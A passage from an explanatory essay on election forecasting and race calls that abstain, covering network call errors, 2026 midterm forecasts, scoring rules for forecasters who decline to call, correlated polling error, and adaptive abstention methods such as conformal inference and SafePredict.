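|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 23 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 29 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 74 | 73 | 1 | 0 |
| Over 20,000 | 83 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 243 | 227 | 14 | 2 |

The rule called about 5.7% of the constituencies wrongly. With 241 calls at 99.5% confidence, there should have been one or two errors, but the rule made 14. In the constituencies decided by fewer than 5,000 votes, 18% of the calls were wrong. On average, the rule made its calls with 58% of the votes counted.

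Deb and colleagues shuffled the order of the rounds many times in four constituencies to see whether it had caused the wrong calls. In Baisi, the eventual winner was well behind when the rule called the race with about 55% of the votes counted, but won by 16,312 votes. With the rounds in random order, the rule called Baisi correctly 99.97% of the time. So the real order was probably not random, perhaps because different rounds covered different areas.

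The counting order was only part of the problem. In Hilsa, which was decided by 13 votes, the rule still made a call in 27% of the shuffled counts, and more than half of those calls were wrong. No rule could do much better than a coin toss at naming the winner there, so the rule should have abstained.

Deb and colleagues also tested the rule on simulated counts with five candidates and 50 rounds of about 5,000 votes. When each candidate's underlying support was the same in every round, 0.25% of the counts ended in a wrong call. When support varied independently by about 12 points from round to round, 3.25% did. When the changes in the candidates' support were related to one another, 14.2% of the counts ended in a wrong call and 30% ended without a call, so about 20% of the calls made were wrong.

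### Florida and Arizona

In the 2000 presidential election, the television networks called Florida for Al Gore shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern time, while polls in the west of the state were still open. They withdrew the call about two hours later. Around 2:15 a.m. they called the state, and with it the presidency, for George W. Bush, then withdrew that call before dawn. Bush officially won the state by 537 votes.

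The second call shows how much errors in the formula's two numbers can change the result. Just before the call, the networks' shared data service showed Bush ahead by about 51,000 votes, with an estimated 180,000 still to be counted. By those figures, Gore needed about 64% of the remaining votes. But about 20,000 of Bush's lead came from a reporting error in Volusia County, and about 359,000 votes were actually outstanding. With both figures corrected, Gore needed only about 54%.

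Bush did win, so the networks' call was not an error in the sense used here, even though they had no good grounds for it. The Associated Press (AP) had joined the early call for Gore and withdrawn it, but did not call the state for Bush. In its current account of its methods, the AP uses its refusal to name a winner of that presidential race as the main example of its caution.

The early calls in Arizona in 2020, by contrast, were correct, but they came close to being wrong. Fox News called the state for Joe Biden at 11:20 p.m. on election night, and the AP did so a little before 3 a.m. NBC and the other main networks waited until 12 November. When the AP made its call, Biden led by about 130,000 votes with about 2.6 million counted. Trump needed about 58% of the roughly 790,000 votes that remained. He fell short of that share by less than one percentage point, and Biden won by 10,457 votes.

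The Fox and AP calls were right, but a desk whose 99.5% confidence was justified should seldom see a lead shrink by more than nine-tenths. This can happen by chance, and one state isn't enough evidence to tell whether the analysts were overconfident or unlucky. NBC's decision to abstain for nine days was safer, and the delay did viewers little harm.

The AP says its 2020 election calls were 99.9% accurate across all US races, and 100% accurate for the presidential and congressional races in each state. Unlike presidential forecasters, it makes enough calls for its record to be good evidence of its accuracy. If errors were independent, five in 5,000 calls would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.2% on its error rate.

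That average also includes many easy races. In 2024 the AP declared winners in nearly 2,000 uncontested races and about 4,500 contested ones, according to WBUR (2024). A 99.9% record over all 6,500 would mean six or seven wrong calls, and if all of them were in 200 very close races, the error rate in those races would be at least 3%. PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026) reports that the AP declared more than 11,000 winners in the 2026 primaries alone. At 99.9%, about 11 of those calls would be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with Meir's account that the AP aims to be right 100% of the time.

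### The midterms of November 2026

One week after the 2026 midterms, more than a dozen races were still too early to call, according to an AP story in The Intelligencer, *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026). In Mississippi's Senate race, the Democrat Scott Colom led the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith, by about 2,600 votes. Nobody knew exactly how many ballots were left. Mississippi has no central system for reporting votes, so the AP had to ask each of the state's 82 counties.

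State officials had processed about 14,200 provisional ballots, which are set aside until someone checks the voter's eligibility, and had accepted about 80% of them. Another 2,700 absentee ballots had not come back. If the count included none of the accepted provisional ballots and every absentee ballot arrived, about 14,000 votes were outstanding and Hyde-Smith needed 59% of them. If the count already included the provisional ballots, she needed 98% of the remaining 2,700. Only the second case justified a call, so it was reasonable for the AP to abstain until it knew whether the provisional ballots had been counted.

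Skinner (2026) reports in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* that only three of the 435 House seats had no winner by 2 December. In Minnesota's 1st District, the Democrat led by 324 votes and a recount was under way. The other two seats, both in Louisiana, would be decided by runoff elections on 12 December because no candidate had won a majority. Counting more of the November votes would not have settled those two races.

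No major news organisation appears to have withdrawn a 2026 call by early December, although a mistake in a minor race could easily go unnoticed. The most striking reversal was of an official result in Ohio's 44th House District, where officials certified on 23 November that the Republican, Edward Schimmel, had won by 40 votes. Lucas County then found 2,567 early ballots that staff had left out when they rebuilt an election database (Carbonaro, 2026, *Ohio election flips to Democrat after officials find uncounted ballots*). The corrected count put the Democrat, David Fournier, ahead by 312 votes, and a recount confirmed his win (Mock, 2026, *Recount confirms win for Ohio Democrat who flipped state House seat*).

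A forecaster who took the certified count as complete would have assumed no votes were outstanding and given Schimmel a 100% chance of winning. The AP's 2020 limit for state legislative races, which ruled out election-night calls on margins under 100 votes, would have kept a decision desk from calling this race on a 40-vote lead. A fixed limit like this gives some protection against counting errors that a model of the remaining vote leaves out, even if it looks crude by comparison.

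## Comparing a forecaster who abstains with one who always answers

A forecaster who abstains before election day can't make the call later, as a decision desk can, so readers should ask what they gain from the abstention. The share of remaining calls that are right is a misleading measure of this, because abstaining removes the hard races from the record.

In 100 hypothetical two-candidate races, the favourite has a 99% chance of winning in 60, 90% in 25 and 60% in 15. Three forecasters know these probabilities. The first always names the favourite, the second does so only when the underdog's chance is 10% or less, and the third only when it is 5% or less.

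| Rule | Calls | Expected wrong calls | Error among calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 9.1 | 9.1% |
| 10% rule | 85 | 3.1 | 3.6% |
| 5% rule | 60 | 0.6 | 1.0% |

The forecaster with the 5% rule and the one who always answers have the same information, and they name the same winner in every race they both call. But the one with the 5% rule looks nine times as accurate if we count only the races each forecaster answers.

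Forecasters do report their records with toss-ups left out. FiftyPlusOne, a forecasting site run by G. Elliott Morris, tested its model on past House and Senate races, using only the data available before each election. The model's favourites lost 83 of 2,129 races. Without the toss-ups, in which the leader had less than a 65% chance, there were eight wrong House calls and no wrong Senate calls, so toss-ups accounted for the other 75 misses. If the leaders in those races had about a 57% chance on average, 75 losses would imply about 175 toss-ups. The call rate would then be about 92%, and the error rate among calls about 0.4%.

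Easy races can also distort a comparison. Nate Silver's site, Silver Bulletin, publishes its congressional and gubernatorial model with and without expert ratings. With the ratings, the model typically calls one or two more races correctly out of about 500, which raises accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. If only 50 of those races were in real doubt, the gain among those 50 would be 2 to 4 points.

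### Error at the same call rate

A fairer method ranks each forecaster's races from most to least certain and plots the error rate among the called races as more are called. In the example, the expected error rate stays at 1% until the forecaster has called 60 races, then rises to 3.6% at 85 races and 9.1% at 100. All three forecasters are on this curve, so none is better informed than the others. A forecaster with better information would have a lower curve.

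Suppose a rival calls 60 of the 100 races and gets two wrong, for an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 9.1% for the forecaster who always answers. If the forecaster who always answers also publishes probabilities, readers can pick out that forecaster's 60 surest calls and expect only 0.6 errors among them, so the rival is worse at the same call rate.

Each forecaster should choose which 60 races to count. Scoring both on the rival's 60 would favour the rival, who picked races they had good information about. A forecaster who names winners without giving any measure of confidence can be compared this way only at a call rate of 100%.

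Two curves can also cross. A campaign insider who knows a few districts very well might have the lowest error at a 10% call rate and the highest at 90%. Researchers sometimes reduce a curve to its average height over all call rates. For the 100 races, this average is about 2.2%, compared with 9.1% for somebody who knows the favourites but picks which races to call at random. The average weights every call rate equally, but a publisher will use only one, so publishers would do better to compare forecasters at the rate they intend to use.

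### Putting a price on abstaining

Another approach is to charge for abstentions. Let a wrong call cost 1 and an abstention cost a. The expected totals for the 100 races are then

- 9.1 for always answering,
- 3.1 + 15a for the 10% rule,
- 0.6 + 40a for the 5% rule.

The 10% rule beats always answering when 3.1 + 15a is below 9.1, which means a is below 0.4. The 5% rule beats the 10% rule when 0.6 + 40a is below 3.1 + 15a, which means a is below 0.1. If a is below 0.01, never making a call is better still.

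| Cost of an abstention, relative to a wrong call | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Never call |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 5% rule |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 10% rule |
| Above 0.40 | Always answer |

These boundaries are the underdogs' chances in the three groups of races, as Chow's rule implies. Comparing only the two extremes, the 5% rule and always answering, would hide the best choice. With a penalty of 0.2 per abstention, the 10% rule totals 6.1, compared with 8.6 for the 5% rule and 9.1 for always answering.

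Without a penalty for abstaining, forecasters have a reason to abstain too often. Gelman and colleagues suggest that forecasters may fear missing the result more than they value a precise forecast, and report hearing of news editors who didn't want to "call the race" early whatever their model showed. Whoever compares the forecasters should set the penalty before the results come in, because afterwards each forecaster can find one that favours their record.

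### Credit for a shorter list

A fixed penalty for abstaining treats all abstentions alike, but a forecaster who narrows a five-candidate primary to two names tells readers more than one who lists all five. Discounted credit reflects this difference. It gives a set of k names a score of 1/k if the set contains the winner and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster who listed two names would get 1/2 if either of them won, and the one who listed all five would get 1/5 whoever won.

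This score has an awkward property. If the names on the list have chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, the expected credit is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)/k,

which is the average of their chances. An average can't be higher than its largest member, so a forecaster never expects to gain by adding a name to the favourite's. In the 100 races, always answering earns 90.9 points, the 10% rule 89.4 and the 5% rule 79.4.

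Anyone who thinks a justified abstention is better than a guess has to give it more credit. If a list of two earns 0.65 instead of 0.5, the 10% rule scores about 91.7 points, which puts it ahead. In two-candidate races, a credit of 0.65 equals an abstention penalty of 0.35, so the choice of credit determines which forecaster scores higher, just as the choice of penalty does.

### Abstaining from part of a forecast

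When a forecast covers a series of future times, a forecaster can answer for some of them and abstain on the rest. In *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing so. A program could forecast the whole series or nothing, forecast from the first step and stop early, or forecast any unbroken stretch. It estimates the squared error at each step, subtracts a fixed reward for every step it forecasts, and picks the stretch with the lowest total. The researchers set the reward so that the program reaches the required call rate.

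Their example of a forecast that should start late is traffic after a crash, which is hard to predict at first and easier once the road clears. Suppose the expected errors for the next five hours are 9, 6, 3, 2 and 2, and the reward is 4 for each hour forecast. For every forecast that starts with the first hour, the total error minus the total reward is above zero, so a program that must start there abstains completely. A program that can start anywhere forecasts hours three to five, for a net total of 7 − 12, or −5.

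Stradiotti and colleagues compared methods on 24 public datasets at target call rates from 70% to 95%. Their all-or-nothing version had a lower error than three earlier methods on 22 of the 24 datasets. It reduced error by an average of 14% compared with two of those methods and 19% compared with the third. Part of this gain may come from better forecasts rather than better decisions about when to abstain, because the earlier methods trained their forecasting networks in different ways.

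The three new versions are easier to compare because they share a forecaster. Stopping early reduced the error by a further 7%, and choosing the starting point freely reduced it by another 2%. The second gain was small because forecasts usually get worse with time, so the best stretch usually begins at the first step. Always forecasting the same opening portion did worst. Stradiotti and colleagues assume that the past and future series are exchangeable, which is easier to defend for readings from many similar sensors than for a sequence of elections.

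### Is 50–50 a forecast?

On the eve of the 2024 presidential election, Nate Silver's model gave Trump and Harris equal chances, and the New York Times polling averages had them within a point in six swing states. After Trump won all seven swing states, the computer scientist Ben Recht and the humanities scholar Leif Weatherby wrote that forecasters had given up that year and that the result was supposed to have been very close.

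Gelman replied in 2025 that a bookmaker who offers even odds on two well-matched teams hasn't given up, and neither has a weather service that announces a 50% chance of rain. He also pointed out that the forecasters had not promised a narrow result. Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, had written before the vote that if the polling error of 2020 recurred, Trump would win all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes, which is the total he won. A four-point error the other way would have given Harris 319.

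A reader told only that the prediction set was {Harris, Trump} would have learned none of this. Gelman and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that predict only a winner. Landslides such as 1972 and 1984 are easy to predict, and naming the winner of a near-tie such as 1960 or 2000 deserves no more credit than guessing a coin toss. A forecast of vote shares has a measurable error in every election, so each result helps to improve the model. Their argument applies equally to sets of possible winners.

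For the 100 races, the Brier score gives a rough measure of how much information is lost. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The accurate probabilities have an expected average score of 0.064. If a call counts as 100% and an abstention as 50%, the 10% rule scores 0.069, always answering scores 0.091, and the 5% rule scores 0.106. By this measure, a well-chosen abstention rule loses little information, while an overcautious one does worse than naming every favourite.

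Crane and Martin would reject treating an abstention as 50%, because they want to interpret only very small probabilities. They also object that no single result can show a middling probability to be wrong. But no single result can show an abstention to be wrong in a two-candidate race either, so their rule is easier to check than a probability forecast only in the races where it makes a call.

Their case is stronger when the forecaster doesn't trust any one model. If some credible models give a candidate a 20% chance and others give 80%, publishing 50% would hide the disagreement, and so would abstaining without explanation.

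Small changes in the vote forecast also change win probabilities a great deal. In an example from the 2020 election, Gelman and colleagues suppose that Biden needed 51.7% of the two-party vote to win and that a model forecast 54%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, which gave him an 87.5% chance. Lowering the forecast by half a point cut his chance to 81.6%, and no forecaster can measure opinion that finely. A reader should give little weight to the difference between 82% and 87%, but a forecaster with a threshold at 85% would have to call the race at the higher figure and abstain at the lower one.

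A forecaster whose odds are good doesn't need to abstain, because readers can apply their own threshold. If the odds may be bad, it is worth publishing the range of odds from credible models alongside them.

### When somebody has to act

Stradiotti and colleagues justify abstaining by arguing that a person can then make the decision or collect more data. Abstaining helps only if the person's judgment, or a forecast made with the extra data, would be better than the withheld forecast.

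Suppose a user has to bet on all 100 races and tosses a coin whenever the forecaster abstains. With the 10% rule, the user expects 3.1 errors from the forecaster's calls and 7.5 from the coin, a total of 10.6. Betting on every favourite would give 9.1. With the 5% rule, the total rises to 20.6, because the user also tosses a coin in 25 races whose favourites had a 90% chance. Abstaining in the 60–40 races reduces the expected number of errors only if the user's alternative is right more than 60% of the time.

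Users also need different thresholds. An importer who would lose $1 million if one party won, and who can insure against the loss for $100,000, should buy the insurance if that party's chance of winning is above 10%. A prediction set at level 0.10 is enough for that decision, but if the premium were $300,000, the importer would need a set at level 0.30. One accurate probability would work in both cases, which is probably the best practical argument for publishing it.

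### How readers take a win probability

Accurate probabilities are of limited use if readers misunderstand them. Cable news mentioned probability forecasts about 16 times a day during the 2016 campaign, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*. The article summarises experiments by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes in which win probabilities led people to think a race was less competitive than it was. The researchers suggested that such forecasts could also affect donations and volunteering, but could not establish that they changed the 2016 result.

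Silver objected that people in the experiments were underconfident, because they lowered the probabilities they saw. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested how both sides could be right. A person who hears that a candidate has a 75% chance of winning may reduce it to 65% and still picture a landslide, underestimating the chance of winning but overestimating the margin.

Urminsky and Shen found the same confusion in their experiments. In one with 1,163 participants, people who saw Clinton's chance of winning guessed that she would get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. People who saw the vote forecast underestimated her chance of winning. Publishing vote shares instead of win probabilities would therefore lead to a different misreading.

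The dispute over turnout is harder to settle. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found no significant effect when they asked people whether they would vote, but 93% said yes, which left little room for an effect to show. They did find an effect in a game in which voting had a cost. Urminsky and Shen pooled four of their studies, with 854 participants, and found no significant effect on people's intentions. Gelman thought their data too noisy to rule out an effect that could matter in a close election. There is good evidence that readers confuse chances with margins, but a game and stated intentions are weak evidence about turnout in a real election.

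These experiments compared win probabilities with vote shares, so they don't show how readers would interpret an abstention. Recht and Weatherby misread even odds to mean that the result would be close, and readers could easily misread a "no call" headline the same way.

### Two rules for the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) collects most of the final forecasts, including prices from the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi. *US midterm elections 2026* gives the figures from the polling company Focaldata, which published it. *Democrats now have a 2-in-3 chance* (Cillizza, Skelley and Murrell, 2026) gives the election data company Decision Desk HQ's Senate figure from the day before the vote. The table shows what a forecaster would have done with each probability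 under a 5% rule and a 20% rule.

| Forecast | Democrats' chance, House | House: 5% rule | House: 20% rule | Democrats' chance, Senate | Senate: 5% rule | Senate: 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focaldata | 99% | Call | Call | 67% | No call | No call |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | Call | Call | 79% | No call | No call |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | Call | Call | 82% | No call | Call |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | No call | Call | 76% | No call | No call |
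| Kalshi | 94% | No call | Call | 75.5% | No call | No call |
| The Economist | 92–93% | No call | Call | about 50% | No call | No call |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | No call | Call | 65% | No call | No call |

The 5% rule produces three calls for the House and none for the Senate, and the 20% rule produces seven for the House and one for the Senate. All of these calls would have been right. Two more forecasters, Split Ticket at 92–93% and VoteHub at 89%, would have called the House, but only under the 20% rule.

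FiftyPlusOne narrowly misses a Senate call. On election morning, *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) gave FiftyPlusOne's Senate figure as 79% in one place and 80% in another, and 80% would have been enough. It also gave the House figure as 99%, which does not affect the result. Silver, at 82%, came close to calling the Senate in words. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Democratic House majority looked "all but certain" and that the polls pointed to a Democratic Senate as well.

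Naming the favourite was the best policy in this election. Any forecaster with a clear favourite would have made no errors, while the abstainers would have incurred a penalty for every abstention. The same is true whenever the favourites win. Abstaining can do better only in a year like 2016, when the favourite lost, so the midterms can't show which policy is better in the long run.

With the forecasts from earlier in the year, however, abstaining would have avoided a wrong call. On 15 July, Decision Desk HQ (2026) gave Democrats a 62% chance of winning the House and Republicans a 57% chance of keeping the Senate. A forecaster who always answers would have named both favourites and been wrong about the Senate. Under either rule, the abstaining forecaster would have made no call for either chamber.

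A forecaster can also treat the two chambers as one question with four answers. Cillizza and colleagues report that, the day before the vote, Decision Desk HQ gave Democrats an 84% chance of winning the House, 65% the Senate and 63% both. That leaves 21% for a Democratic House with a Republican Senate, 14% for Republicans winning both, and 2% for a Republican House with a Democratic Senate. Suppose the forecaster adds outcomes to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches at least 80%. The set then contains the Democratic sweep and the Democratic House with a Republican Senate, so the forecaster calls the House and abstains on the Senate. At 95%, the set also includes the Republican sweep, so the forecaster calls neither chamber.

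### Toss-ups that lean

The experts who rate individual races differed again, as they had in 2016. Morris and Marriner report that the Cook Political Report left six Senate races as toss-ups in its last ratings (Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio and Texas), while Sabato's Crystal Ball left none.

A toss-up rating can still carry information. In Cook's final House ratings for the midterms from 2010 to 2022, the president's party won about 40% of the toss-ups. A forecaster who always picked the opposing party in those races would have been right about 60% of the time.

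Morris and Marriner used such records to convert three sets of 2026 ratings into chances of winning each chamber. On average, Democrats had about a 76% chance of winning the Senate, compared with about 62% when each toss-up was treated as 50–50 and each leaning race as 75–25. A rival can exploit a pattern in a forecaster's abstentions, so a fair comparison should examine the results of the races the forecaster didn't call.

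Based on the middle of the simulated results, the same ratings implied that Democrats would win 235 to 241 House seats. Two days after the election, Morris put their total, including projected wins, at 255 to 260. Anyone who used the ratings to call the House for Democrats was right, but the ratings underestimated the win by at least 14 seats, an error that a record of right and wrong calls would not include.

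### How long it takes to rank forecasters

Morris ranks FiftyPlusOne first for the House and second for the Senate by Brier score. The ranking is the site's own, but the arithmetic is simple. When Democrats win, the forecaster who gave them the highest chance gets the best score. Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi in both chambers on all 95 days from August to Election Day. Each chamber's daily forecasts were all scored against the same result, so the 95 days were not separate tests. If Republicans had held the House, Kalshi would have won there on all 95 days.

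Only a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, so Morris is mistaken in describing that score as the mark of perfect calibration. The perfectly calibrated probabilities for the 100 races have an average score of 0.064. The House result was only 1.17 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's 98% forecast as under Decision Desk HQ's 84%. Morris accepts that small differences in modelling could have put any of the forecasters first.

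Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many presidential elections a forecaster needs to be 95% sure of outscoring a pundit who tosses a coin. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 elections. With 95% accuracy the forecaster needs six, with 65% accuracy 65, and with 55% accuracy 559, which would take more than 2,200 years. After a single election, the forecaster with 75% accuracy is ahead of the pundit with probability 37.5%, behind with probability 12.5%, and otherwise tied.

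Part of the wait comes from the pundit's luck, since the same 75% forecaster needs only nine elections to have a 95% chance of being right more than half the time. But comparing two good forecasters takes far longer. Grimmer and colleagues imagined elections in which the favourite's true chance of winning is always 89%. A forecaster who always says 89% would need 100 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than one who always says 70%, and 2,588 years to have the same chance against one who always says 85%.

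Grimmer and colleagues also simulated results for every state, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. They then counted how many elections it would take to reliably distinguish that model from four other forecasts, which were worse by construction.

| Other forecast | Elections needed, using state Brier scores | Elections needed, using the share of states called correctly |
|---|---|---|
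| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 27 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 |
| PredictIt (a betting market) | 22 | 23 |

Scoring the probabilities was faster than scoring the named winners in all four comparisons, and far faster for The Economist. Two forecasters can favour the same candidate in nearly every state and still differ in how sure they are, which a list of winners doesn't show. These results are good evidence for Gelman's side of the argument about information. Real waits would be longer, because the simulation assumes that elections never change in character.

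Abstaining makes the wait for a wrong call even longer. A forecaster who calls half of all presidential elections, each with a 95% chance of being right, should expect one wrong call in 160 years. The forecaster would mostly abstain on close elections, where forecasters are most likely to predict different winners.

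## When the guarantee fails, and what can be done

With so few elections to learn from, a forecaster can go decades without noticing that a 5% limit on the chance of a wrong call has failed. Forecasters who know the usual ways such limits fail can more easily spot the signs in a record, and some of the failures can be fixed.

### Forty calls and one polling miss

Suppose a forecaster calls 40 states, each with a 5% chance of error. The expected number of wrong calls is 40 × 0.05, or two, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance of eight or more wrong calls is about 0.07%, or once in 1,400 elections.

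Now suppose that all 40 calls are for the same party, and that in one election in ten the polls overstate that party's support everywhere. Each call has a 32% chance of being wrong in those elections, compared with 2% in the others. The average is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%, which is still 5%.

| | Independent errors | One shared miss in ten elections |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong calls | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no wrong calls | 13% | 40% |
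| Chance of eight or more | 0.07% | 9.7% |

The shared miss makes a disaster more than 100 times as likely, but it also makes a perfect night three times as likely, so in most years the forecaster looks better than the 5% limit. (If the calls were split evenly between the parties, a miss would endanger half of them and make the other half safer.)

The correlation between any two such calls is 0.17, so by the variance formula that Grimmer and colleagues use, 40 of them carry about as much information about the error rate as five independent calls. Even ten elections may not be enough, because there is a 35% chance that none of them has the shared miss. In that case, the forecaster would expect about eight wrong calls in 400, and the binomial limit, which assumes independence, would put the error rate below 3.6% when it is really 5%.

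In a record of past forecasts, shared error appears as misses that cluster in the same year and go in the same direction. Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races in the midterms. If the misses were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 230 elections. Morris mostly blames the pollsters' models of who would vote.

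The polling averages had the wrong leader in few races, partly because candidates who were already ahead did better than their polls. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists two wrong leaders, in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race, where Republicans led by 2.3 and 2.6 points. A forecaster who allowed for ordinary polling error would have abstained in both. In Georgia's Senate race, Jon Ossoff led by 8.6 points and won by 18 in the early count. A miss of that size in the other direction would have made a fairly safe call wrong.

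### Putting the shared miss into the model

The main fix is to include an error that moves many states together. Chance's *Epic Fail?* shows the effect of leaving it out. Multiplying FiveThirtyEight's 2016 chances for Trump in three similar states, 21.1%, 23% and 16.5%, gives him a 1 in 125 chance of winning all three. This calculation treats the states as independent, which FiveThirtyEight's model did not do. If the three had always moved together, the chance would have been 16.5%.

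*Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) found that switching from independent to correlated errors made a Trump win about four times as likely in its simulations of 2016. An earlier version accidentally based the correlations on the wrong states' demographics, and its results were similar. Including some correlation therefore seems to matter more than getting its exact pattern right.

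The size of the shared error matters a great deal, though. Nautilus' *The Devil in the Polling Data* considers a state where Clinton leads by 3.5 points and a model gives her a 99% chance of winning. A shared error of 2 points reduces that to 84%, and an error of 4 points reduces it to 37%. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) points out that you can't tell from one election's polls how large an error they all share.

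Past elections are a better guide to the size of polling errors than to their direction. The pollsters' association AAPOR found in its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) that late polls overstated Democratic margins by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. Morris found that polls in 2026 understated Democrats by an average of 3.5 points, so a forecaster who corrected for the earlier bias would have adjusted in the wrong direction. It seems safer to allow for a large error in either direction.

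Adding extra error to each state separately is a poor substitute for modeling how errors are correlated between states. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) suggests that FiveThirtyEight did this in 2020. In the simulations where Trump won California, he won the presidency only 60% of the time, although a Republican who carried California would almost certainly be winning nearly everywhere. But fifty states have 1,225 pairs, and *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021), which discusses The Economist's 2020 forecast, says there were far too few data to estimate the correlations without strong assumptions.

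A forecaster who wants at most a 5% chance of even one wrong call in 40 can use the Bonferroni correction again, which sets the level for each call at 0.05/40, or 0.125%. The correction works however the errors are related, but it requires abstaining in most competitive states.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Conformal prediction requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, so it can fail when conditions change. The sign is a run of errors that starts at some date and continues. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, respond by changing the level after every result. Let α be the target error rate and αₜ the level the forecaster uses for case t. Let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set left out the true outcome and 0 if it didn't. The next level is

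αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ sets the size of the steps. With α at 0.05 and γ at 0.005, the value used in their experiments, an error lowers the level by 0.00475 and a success raises it by 0.00025. It takes 19 successes to undo one error.

After T cases, the share of errors differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

This holds for any sequence of cases, even one designed to defeat the rule. If the level falls below 0, the rule lists every outcome and can't make an error, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the rule lists nothing and must make an error, so the level falls. The level therefore never goes far below 0 or above 1. Its net change is γ times the gap between αT and the number of errors, so that gap must also stay small.

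With a starting level of 0.05, the bound is 191/T. It is uninformative for the first 191 cases, and guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 cases. Larger steps reduce the number of cases needed but make the level swing more. With γ at 0.05, one error would cut the level from 5% to 0.25%, and a presidential forecaster would then need to call 19 elections in a row correctly, which takes 76 years, to get back to 5%.

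Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the 2020 election, using a simplified version of the Washington Post's election-night model. They predicted a range for Joe Biden's vote in each of about 3,000 counties, aiming for 90% of the ranges to contain the result. They ordered the counties by time zone, with Eastern first and Hawaii last, and randomly within each zone, to imitate the order of reporting on election night. With a fixed level, the share of correct ranges among the latest 300 counties dropped well below 90% when the count moved to a new time zone, but with the adaptive level it stayed close to 90%.

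This is good evidence for a long series of county predictions in which each result is known before the next prediction is made. The method cannot adjust when forty state calls are published on the eve of an election, because the results arrive only after all the calls are out.

We also can't infer much about one election from a long-run error rate. Without reading a poll, a forecaster could list every candidate as a possible winner in 19 of every 20 elections and list nobody in the twentieth. The long-run error rate would be exactly 5%, but the chance of error in any one election would be either zero or 100%.

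### Refusing more often after mistakes

The adaptive level controls errors as a share of all cases, whereas the method in *SafePredict*, by Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, controls them as a share of the calls made. It can use any existing forecaster, following its prediction with probability w and abstaining otherwise. After each result, it multiplies the odds of making the next call, w/(1 − w), by e^(ηε) if the forecaster was right and by e^(−η(1−ε)) if the forecaster was wrong. Here ε is the target error and η controls how fast the odds change.

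With a target of 5% and η = 1, one mistake reduces a 90% chance of making a call to 78%, and three in a row reduce it to 34%. As with the adaptive level, 19 correct predictions undo one mistake.

Let N be the expected number of calls, V the variance of that number, and w₀ the starting probability of abstaining. With the best choice of η, expected wrong calls divided by expected calls is at most

ε + 2(1 − ε)√(V × ln(1/w₀))/N.

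V is never larger than N, so when w₀ is one half, the excess over the target is at most about 1.6/√N. After 1,000 calls, that could still allow 10% error against a 5% target. Because V isn't known in advance, the practical version estimates it along the way, and its bound allows about 3.4 times as much excess.

The bound needs no assumptions about the cases or the forecaster, but the number of calls depends on the forecaster's accuracy. SafePredict abstains only a finite number of times if the forecaster's own long-run error is below the target, and eventually abstains almost always if that error is above it. Kocak and colleagues also give a version that keeps w above a small minimum, so that calls resume quickly when a forecaster improves after a period of high error.

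The basic method is poorly suited to a single election because it doesn't account for how close the race is. On the same day, a landslide and a near-tie have the same chance of being called, and a random draw determines whether a call is made. A newspaper could therefore decline to call a state as safe as Wyoming, which an editor would struggle to explain to readers. Kocak and colleagues found that combining the method with a confidence threshold often reduced the number of refusals, and an election forecaster would want to use this combination.

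### When an adversary supplies some of the cases

An adversary who keeps the forecaster making mistakes can make SafePredict abstain on every case, including ordinary ones. Researchers have recently studied whether a program can resist this. In their model, some cases are "clean", meaning independent draws from one source, and an adversary inserts any number of others. The program is never told which are which. Mistakes count against it on all cases, but abstentions count only on clean ones.

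*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts the work early. A wrong guess wastes time, and a hostile program could try to cause wrong guesses. The processor can abstain by waiting until it knows which way the program branches.

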